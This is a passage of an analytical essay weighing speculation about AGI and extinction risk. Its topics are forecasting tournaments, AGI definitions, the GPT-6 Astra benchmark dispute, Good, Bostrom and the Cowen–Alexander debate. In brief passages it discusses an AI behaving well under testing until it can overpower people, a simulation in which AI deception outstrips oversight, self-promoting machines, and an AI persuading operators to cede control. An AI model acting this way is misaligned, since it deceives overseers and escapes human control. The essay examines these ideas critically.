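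A reader who commented on the essay noticed another difference between the risks from asteroids and AI. Scientists can calculate the danger from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect one, and a government can use that figure to decide how much deflection is worth. AI has no such baseline, because only people can create the danger, and the companies that develop AI also work to make it controllable, since that makes it a better product. A single probability of extinction therefore combines the danger of the technology with the forecaster's guess about how people will respond. Forecasters could partly separate the two by giving, for example, one figure for a world with compulsory safety tests and another for a world without them.

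### The tournament of 2022

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence comes from a study they admire, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They deliberated in four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

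The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the experts knew the fields relevant to existential risk, while the superforecasters had a record of accurate short-term predictions.

Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In earlier trials, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to predict what others will say. Where evidence is scarce, a forecaster may score better by guessing what the group already believes. The 2022 medians are now public, which will make such guessing easier in any later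 tournament.

The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell them from zero on the graph. An expert at 12% and a superforecaster in that lowest quarter thus differed by a factor of at least 100. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. Their 12% and 0.25% figures differ by a factor of 48, while the medians of the two groups differ by a factor of only about eight.

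The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. In a follow-up study, they traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined the participants' reasons and found stories rather than the models they had hoped for. For example, an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into giving it control, accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such speculation, but they do not think it makes anyone's guess better than anyone else's.

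Tetlock, who helped to organise the tournament, had anticipated part of the problem. Three months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right.

A spread this wide means that many participants were far from any reasonable figure, but it doesn't show whether they were too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they were too high, because people often become AI researchers out of a belief that AI can change the world, and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, where many people worry about extinction. They acknowledge that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but find these less persuasive and leave them out because, like Casado, they put the burden of proof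 on whoever wants restrictions. Where the burden of proof lies has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring. Under the logarithmic score, which many forecasting sites use, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. A footnote states the result more exactly, saying that she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. Suppose she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The mean is about 0.5%, which is close to the high end. It is not an overestimate, because if she faced many such questions and had judged her uncertainty correctly, about 0.5% of the events would happen.

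### How many questions it takes to catch an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument against trusting track records. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events, each with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% even to an event whose true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

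The number of questions needed depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Narayanan and Kapoor put the number at about 100 million (10⁸) for the logarithmic score and a trillion (10¹²) for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare dangers.

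In their derivation, ε is G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events F's expected logarithmic score is better by an amount of order ε, so his average advantage over all events is of order ε², or about one part in ten thousand. The score on a single question has a variance of about 0.1, because even a perfect forecaster cannot know which events will happen. Over N questions, chance shifts the average score by about √(0.1/N). For that to be much smaller than ε², N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, which is 10⁸. With the Brier score the advantage is only of order ε³, so N rises to 1/ε⁶, or 10¹².

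The size of these numbers comes from the assumption that F and G answer different questions, so that either may simply have the luckier set. A tournament can put the same questions to both. Whenever the true probability is 1% or more, F and G then give the same answer and get the same score, and all the luck on those questions cancels. For an event with a lower true probability p, F's logarithmic score minus G's is ln(p/ε) if the event happens, which is negative, and roughly ε − p if it does not, which is positive. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this difference has

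mean ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

variance ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the mean is 1.645 standard errors above zero. This requires N = 1.645² × variance ÷ mean² = 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000 questions. Only about 1,080 of these concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the others contribute nothing to the comparison, so an organiser who asked only about these rare events would need only that many questions. The same steps for the Brier score give a mean of ε³/3, a variance of ε⁴/3 and similar totals.

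| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, rare events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 10⁸ | about 108,000 | about 1,080 |
| Brier | about 10¹² | about 81,000 | about 810 |

About a thousand questions are enough because G gives 1% to each of the 1,080 rare events, so he should expect about eleven to happen, and only about five do. With so few events, the standard-error formula is only approximate. A more careful count for the logarithmic score raises the requirement by nearly a third, but the requirement is still several hundred times smaller than 10⁸.

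So a habit of overestimating rare dangers is detectable in principle but would be hard to detect in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covered 38 resolved questions, far short of a thousand. The rare events also have to be independent of one another, and the events in a thousand questions about the same few AI companies would not be.

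A larger difficulty is that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly disbelieve a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. A forecaster who was accurate about a thousand bank failures and burst dams might still know nothing about AI. If extinction from AI were one of a hundred independent risks of the same kind, the experts' 3% would be easy to test, because at 3% each the chance of escaping all hundred would be under 5%. But there is only one such risk, so the lack of a reference class remains a serious objection even though the scoring argument has mostly failed.

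### A reply from the forecasters

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, answered the essay in 2024. He wrote that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words that readers understand differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but they do not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible. Someone who states a probability stakes their reputation on it, and others can later see who was repeatedly wrong.

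His example was the war in Ukraine. On 11 December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Four days later, the combined forecast of about a hundred people was 34%. It reached 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During the same weeks one magazine wrote that Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine", and a broadcaster published an article flatly denying that Russia would invade. Anyone can calculate how far off the Metaculus forecast was on each date, but the magazine can always say that "probably" left room for an invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they agree that track records have proved invaluable in geopolitics and deny only that the same accountability extends to forecasts of extinction.

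The Metaculus employee thought it could, through events that might happen first. Suppose Ann puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and Ben puts it at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if a cyberattack carried out with AI shut down the US power grid for a day. Ann gives such an attack a 1% chance and says it would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Ben gives it an 80% chance and says it would raise his only to 10.2%. Ann's forecast of the attack will look much worse than Ben's if it happens, and better if it never does.

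These figures, which are his although the names are not, are inconsistent. If the attack has a 1% chance and would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the overall risk must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times Ann's starting figure, so she must change at least one of her three numbers. If she had said only that extinction was very unlikely, that the attack was unlikely and that it would make her more concerned, nobody could have caught the contradiction. This is a good argument for stating probabilities even when no outcome will ever test them.

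Consistency is still a weak requirement, because Ann could correct her figures and remain thousands of times less worried than Ben. Short-range results haven't shown which of them to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Forecasters should therefore state their numbers, but a government still has little reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%.

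Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing this. They regard surveys that merely poll researchers and report the combined figure as misinformation that policymakers should ignore. They also favour forecasts of milestones, such as scores on particular tests or effects on employment. These events are neither unique nor very rare, so a forecaster can build up a relevant track record. Preparing for job losses also needs less justification than stopping AI development would.

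Forecasts of milestones can also mislead when a milestone's name suggests more than its definition. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus had together given a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the fine print defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they took the forecast at face value, they would want the safe transition to AGI to be a global priority. Under the actual definition, they agreed with the 96% but thought it was little help even in predicting whether AI would replace workers.

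### Is AGI too vague to test?

Other critics would stop using AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they have the same aim. Another, which they call supercharging bad science, applies directly to speculation. When researchers do not specify what a concept covers, no result can refute a claim about it, and nobody can check whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

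Vagueness also makes it easier for researchers to fool themselves. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, whereas exploratory research looks for ideas in unfamiliar areas. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often present exploration as confirmation. This is easy to do when the goal is AGI, because nobody has written down what would count as failure, and almost any improvement can pass for progress.

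The word "general" is as problematic as "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers may mean by it. A general system may be one that performs many different tasks, one that people could train for any task, or one that can handle data unlike anything in its training. Some people call a system general because its performance surprises them. An AI system can improve in one of these respects but not the others, so two researchers can look at the same results and disagree about whether AI has become more general without either being wrong.

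More careful science would not settle the definition either, because calling something intelligent involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a disputed concept can still be useful, as disagreements about privacy and fairness have helped bring conflicting values into the open. For AI research, though, they recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one contested one. Someone could follow this advice and still expect AI to become extremely capable.

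In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) are more suspicious, arguing that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people trying to build it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender write that promises of AGI attract investment and public money and help to justify limits on regulation. They advise readers to ask which social or political problems someone talking about AGI would like to cover up.

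The profit test is precise enough for an accountant to apply, but it is a bad definition of intelligence, because a dull program with a captive market might pass and a brilliant one that its makers gave away would fail. So the problem with the term AGI is that it has many rival definitions, some of them precise, rather than none. The financial motives, like those of Andreessen and Casado, are only a reason to check the claims.

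Critics who call the term AGI vague also limit what they can say against claims about it. If "AGI is near" has no clear meaning, it is neither true nor false, and a critic can say only that the speaker has not yet made a definite claim. Hanna and Bender go further than an argument about definitions allows when they call AGI a myth.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing definition

The trouble with the term became very public in September 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era and said he personally thought "we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

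Huang had already declared once that year that AGI had arrived. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that by this he meant an AI agent able to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he gave 100,000 such agents a zero percent chance of building a company like Nvidia. Between the two announcements, he called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. His September post also mentioned how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra.

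Much of the excitement came from one benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of unfamiliar, turn-based environments, like simple video games, in which an AI agent has to explore and work out the goal without instructions. People can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next and which tools it can use.

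ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The adapter run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the standard one. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did, since Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

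Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's model in the same way, so its scores are the ones to use for comparisons. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on it, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. Many news reports, including TNW's first report, compared 99.9% with 7.8% instead.

OpenAI had argued since July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness understated what its models could do. The argument has some force, since a person playing these games remembers what she was just thinking. But the 99.9% is then a score for the model and the software around it together. TNW reports that Nvidia had built a harness with which another company's model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

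People who accepted both of Astra's scores still disagreed about AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, but the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

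Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, performance at work matters more than performance on puzzles. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Neither score compares Astra with people doing the same tasks, so they cannot show whether it outperforms humans at most paid work.

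In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a persistent critic of language models, called the benchmark result impressive but no proof of AGI. He wanted to see instead whether Astra could make progress on ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. According to the AGI Society, the two had specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus later estimated Astra might manage one or two.

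François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, had proposed another criterion, that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. One new test of that kind is enough to show that AGI is not here, but its arrival could become clear only after people had tried for some time to devise one and failed. By Chollet's own standard, a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore cannot show that AGI has arrived. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had doubted in 2025 that his approach does more good than harm, because each new benchmark sets off another race for the top score, with heavy press coverage.

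### Claims that do not need the term

Defenders of speculation can answer the charge of vagueness by making narrower claims. If a forecaster says that some AI system will complete eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks by a certain date, others can check the claim, whatever AGI means. Fears about AI can also be stated without the term. Cotra's worry about recursive self-improvement depends on what the resulting systems could do, not on whether they are called general. The critics have a good case against an undefined "AGI by 2030", but almost none against a forecast that specifies a task, a success rate and a date.

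A precise measure can still be a bad one. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares poor measures of intelligence to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day, a definition that would leave us understanding happiness less well than before. The exam question on Metaculus had this fault, because making it precise enough to score removed most of what anyone wanted to know about human-level AI.

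A forecaster who wants others to take a narrow claim seriously therefore has to say why it matters. She might argue that a system able to do eight of the ten tasks could also do most office jobs. That is speculation too, but other people can examine it and eventually test it. If an AI system completes the eight tasks but fails at most of the office work companies give it, she was wrong about the connection, even though her forecast came true.

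## The case for structured speculation

Defenders of structured speculation can accept much of this criticism. They need not defend an undefined claim about AGI, or a probability that nobody can explain. They do hold that people should reason about AGI before it exists, and their case has three premises:

1. Researchers need speculation, because it tells them what to look for.
2. Some outcomes of AGI would leave nobody any time to learn from them.
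3. Ignorance of what AGI would do is no reason to assume that it would be safe.

### What makes a speculation good

In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell assumed, without much evidence, that a gas consists of tiny particles in constant motion. From this he worked out, to his surprise, that a gas's viscosity (its resistance to flow) should not depend on its density. A few years later he and his wife Katherine confirmed this at home, in an experiment he would have had little reason to do without the speculation.

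In *Speculation: Within and About Science*, Achinstein calls his view pragmatic. He thinks people can judge a speculation by standards other than evidence, and that these standards depend on what the speculator and the judge know and want. In 1860, someone hoping for a new theory of gases could have praised Maxwell, while someone who wanted settled facts for a textbook could reasonably have ignored him. But Achinstein does not say what the pragmatic standards are, and Schindler finds him "disappointingly unclear" about them.

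In *Science & Speculation*, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2021) looks at how scientists use the word "speculation" and concludes that a hypothesis is speculative when its purpose is to be productive, whatever the evidence for it. It may open a new area of research, support the development of a theory or an experiment, show that something is possible, or connect separate bodies of knowledge. Suppose fossils show that a species died out at about the time grassland replaced forest. The guess that the species could not cope with grassland connects what biologists know about the animal with what they know about the spread of grasses, and it suggests where to look next.

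Each use of speculation has its own standard. Someone who only wants to show that something is possible needs a story consistent with what is already known, but doesn't have to believe it. Someone who wants to connect two bodies of knowledge needs some evidence for the connection. The right standard also depends on what Currie calls the epistemic situation, meaning the investigators' aims, the means they have, and the obstacles they face.

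Achinstein and Currie agree that a speculation can be good before anyone has evidence for it, but they define speculation differently. Achinstein holds that a claim stops being a speculation once the speaker knows of evidence for it. Currie thinks people can still use a well-supported claim speculatively, and might even use one they know to be false, though he doubts that this happens often. Achinstein's definition suits the AGI dispute better, because people are arguing about claims that lack evidence. Currie's list of the jobs a speculation can do is more useful for deciding which of those claims deserve attention.

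Currie also explains how speculation goes wrong. People may present it as if the evidence already supported it, or the public may take it that way. It may also repeat what everyone already believes. His example, from the philosopher Derek Turner, is a Smithsonian exhibit of a *Tyrannosaurus* fighting a *Triceratops*. No evidence shows that such fights took place, but people enjoy watching duels. Stories of a war between people and machines, or of a machine that solves everything, are open to the same suspicion.

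In earlier work with Kim Sterelny, Currie called speculation idle when it does not guide a search for evidence that would favour one scenario over another. Some speculation about AGI does guide such a search. The decades-old idea that AI might speed up its own development gave METR something definite to measure at Anthropic. By contrast, the 2022 tournament's story of an AI that cools the planet is idle unless somebody can say what would make it more or less likely than rival scenarios.

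The premise about research is therefore true, but it justifies only productive speculation. Opponents also concede very little by accepting it. Casado could do so without giving up anything he said about legislation, since a researcher can look for a danger without thinking it likely.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument about time goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. His central argument takes only a few lines:

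1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

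Good assumed the first two lines and inferred the other three. He also forecast that somebody would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. That error does not affect the argument, which is about what would happen if the machine existed.

The step from better machines to an explosion is the weak one. If every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after fifty generations the latest machine is about 117 times as capable as the first. But if each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Good's definition fits both cases. To get an explosion, he must also assume that improvements do not become too hard to find. Fisher and Severini's question about bottlenecks is whether that assumption holds.

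Good's argument also assumes that the machine will do what it is able to do. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. So the machine's motives already mattered in his account, although the famous passage mentions them only in the condition that the machine be docile. People who quote the passage often leave that condition out, as Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We* does.

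Later writers made the condition central. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's intelligence explosion and treat it as a possible catastrophe to guard against, whereas Good had presented the machine as something people needed for survival.

Bostrom made the point about time explicit. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he argued that people cannot handle threats of extinction by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he also gave Good's explosion a simple formula:

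rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system itself supplies most of the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, growth slows.

Exponential growth can still leave people time, depending on how long each generation takes. If capability grows 10% per generation, it doubles in a little over seven generations. That is about seven years if a generation takes a year, and less than two months if it takes a week. Bostrom distinguished slow transitions, which take decades or longer, from fast ones, which take days or less. People could learn a good deal during a slow transition.

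Bostrom had another reason to distrust observation. An AI system that wanted to overpower people might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so good behaviour in a test would not distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. This is a serious problem for ordinary testing. It is also a problem for Bostrom, because a fear that no amount of good behaviour can count against is close to unfalsifiable. Anyone who holds it should say what other evidence would count against it, such as findings from an examination of the system's internal workings.

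The argument about time depends on whether safeguards take longer to develop than the time between a clear warning and the danger. If safeguards take three years and the warning comes six months ahead, people have to start two and a half years before the warning. If the warning comes ten years ahead, they can wait for it. Nobody could learn from an extinction, but smaller events may come first, as small asteroid impacts do. So waiting for clear evidence would be too late for some possible outcomes, which justifies early work on whatever takes longest to prepare. The argument cannot show that a particular outcome is one of these. Since people can imagine any number of sudden catastrophes, they also need some reason to think that the one in question could happen. Whether a government may compel anyone to act on such reasons is a separate question.

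### Cowen, Alexander and the safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen gave a reason to stop arguing about such catastrophes. He observes in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring. He thinks people now can't predict the effects of AI any better, except in the short term. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thinks pessimism has a psychological cause. Because destroying is easier than creating, a story in which everything ends is much easier to tell than one in which a whole society adapts, so people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into despair. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he supports research on making AI safe and has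 funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considered three possibilities.

Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions rarely kill everyone. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander answers that more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human ancestry, which suggests a risk near 100%. His count is biologically doubtful, since an ancestral species can evolve into its successor without being wiped out. Still, it shows that the low figure depends on the choice of reference class, and Cowen had not defended one.

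Counting possible outcomes doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because the result depends on how many outcomes are listed. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens may want to trade, study people or convert them, or they may be long dead. Someone who lists a hundred outcomes, with the aliens killing everyone as just one of them, could put the danger at 1%. Listing two hundred would lower it to 0.5%, though nothing about the aliens had changed.

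The remaining option is to treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it is real. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet done the study and there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

Alexander says that anyone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has a fault like the one he finds in counting scenarios, because the probability depends on how the question is divided. If someone asks whether AI will kill everyone, rule over people or do neither, the same reasoning gives each answer a third. His personal estimate of 33% for extinction doesn't come from this rule. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but that doesn't make his estimate more useful to a government than the other unexplained figures that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

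But his objection to Cowen does not depend on that estimate, because uncertainty alone cannot make a danger small. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* noted that if people really were radically uncertain about the safety of AI, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

Cowen answered within days in *Thursday assorted links* (2023) on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, calling Alexander's account "a gross misrepresentation". He wrote that Alexander had ignored his point that AI development is "happening anyway", the competition with China, and the possibility that developers can make AI safer only after they see more of it. He added that Alexander had not considered Knightian uncertainty, in which people have no basis for any probability. Alexander replied again, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, they were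 still arguing about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original essay.

Each was partly right about the essay. Alexander's charge is fair when Cowen calls existential risk a distant possibility "just like every other future", because this uses uncertainty to play down one outcome. But Cowen gives a different reason for going ahead with AI. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replies that the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He argues that every choice leads into the unknown, and that with AI people may at least gain something.

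Cowen's best answer is that if slowing down is as uncertain as going ahead, uncertainty is no argument for slowing down. But this answer relies on his predictions that governments will not ban AI, that China will continue if America stops, that international agreements will fail and that the gains from AI will be immense. The political forecasts may be short-term enough for him to make without contradicting himself, but the gains are the sort of longer-term outcome that he says no one can foresee. The fact that AI will arrive in some form also does not determine how fast companies should develop it or how much they should test it first.

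Knightian uncertainty does not settle whether to slow AI development. A common rule under such uncertainty is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That favours slowing down if the worst result would be poverty, but Cowen suspects that a society that turns away from more intelligence may perish too. Comparing these outcomes requires describing futures that nobody has observed and what each depends on. Our ignorance about the future is real, but it gives no more reason to assume disaster than to assume safety.

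Cowen has endorsed such claims himself. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* lists him among the hundreds of people who signed a later statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, bringing great wealth and large-scale job losses.

### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, in Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen also asked for a paper in a refereed scientific journal with a formal model that showed the risk from AGI to be fairly high. GPT-4 could not find one, and neither could the well-informed people he asked. If the risk were 99%, 80% or even 30%, he argued, somebody should be able to model its basic mechanics. He accepted that the lack of a paper did not prove the fears wrong. On the podcast EconTalk, quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he compared AGI risk with Covid and climate change, where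 people can look at a model, decide whether they like it and test it against data.

Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that people worried about AI had written too few formal papers, but he doubted that a model would help much. He wanted to show that AGI seeking power against human wishes is a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would want to investigate further, whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%. This is a good reason for research, but it doesn't support any particular estimate, and Cowen was challenging people who gave very high ones.

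One of them was Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had argued that natural selection would favour AI over people and who put the probability of doom above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen complained that the argument was only verbal, although evolutionary biology and economics have many models that could make it precise.

The economists Ely and Szentes soon modelled this theme in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In their model, competing firms use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of AI itself. Some machines produce efficiently, but others direct production towards making more machines and can displace the efficient ones. Ely and Szentes find that competition between firms will not correct this unless AI is perfectly transparent. Without that transparency, the self-promoting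 machines upset every efficient arrangement, and the only stable competitive outcome reduces human consumption to catastrophic levels. Cowen presented the paper to his readers in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

In Currie's terms this is a possibility proof. It shows that profit-seeking firms would not necessarily protect people from such machines, contrary to what an optimist might assume. It doesn't show that real AI systems promote themselves, or how likely they are to do so. It does give researchers something to measure. No real system is perfectly transparent, so they need to know how much protection partial transparency gives.

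A simpler model shows the limits of the method. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post about Cowen's challenge built a simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, but alignment collapses once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. By the commenter's account, Cowen agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". That is right, because a simulation only works out what its assumptions imply. Models of Covid became evidence when people compared them with case counts.

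Cowen asked for a model from people who claimed to foresee the future with high confidence. This is consistent with his view that nobody can foresee it, because people who claim such confidence should be able to explain how that future would come about.

### When an "if" turns into a "then"

Philosophers of technology argued about speculation before most of them paid attention to AGI. In the 2000s nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, led some ethicists to discuss brain implants, enhanced human beings and the end of ageing. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised them in *If and Then*. He noticed that they often began a sentence with something that might become possible and ended it with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end, the reader has forgotten the "if" and treats an imagined future as a fact.

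Nordmann's example was immortality. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He did not object to this conditional, but enthusiasts drop the condition and accuse anyone who doubts the research of being an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Andreessen argued in much the same way sixteen years later when he made his own accusation of murder.

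Nordmann's objection to the reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to those who fear AI. Suppose a prediction of catastrophe needs five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Every step is likely, but the chance of all five is only about 17%. A writer who drops the "if" after each step treats a fairly unlikely outcome as the expected one. Structured speculation avoids this error by requiring writers to keep the conditions attached to the conclusion, so the objection counts only against careless speculation.

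His other objection would apply even if the speculation contained no errors. He argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not waste it on incredible futures while developments already under way need it. For example, an ethicist who spends a year on machines that may never exist has less time for people whom existing machines have harmed.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, answered in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She called the issue of speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, which need not be what is current or most likely to happen. She warned that if they avoided every speculative scenario, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and give up some of their most important projects.

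Roache is right that likelihood alone cannot settle what deserves attention. Homeowners insure against fire without expecting one. But her criterion is hard to apply to AGI. Suppose a year's work would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the expected benefit would be 8,000 lives, which is more than a year's work certain to save 1,000 people today. If the reduction were only one in a billion, the expected benefit would be eight lives, and the work that saves 1,000 people should come first. Nobody can say confidently which figure is closer, so defenders of speculation cannot make their case just by pointing to how many people might die.

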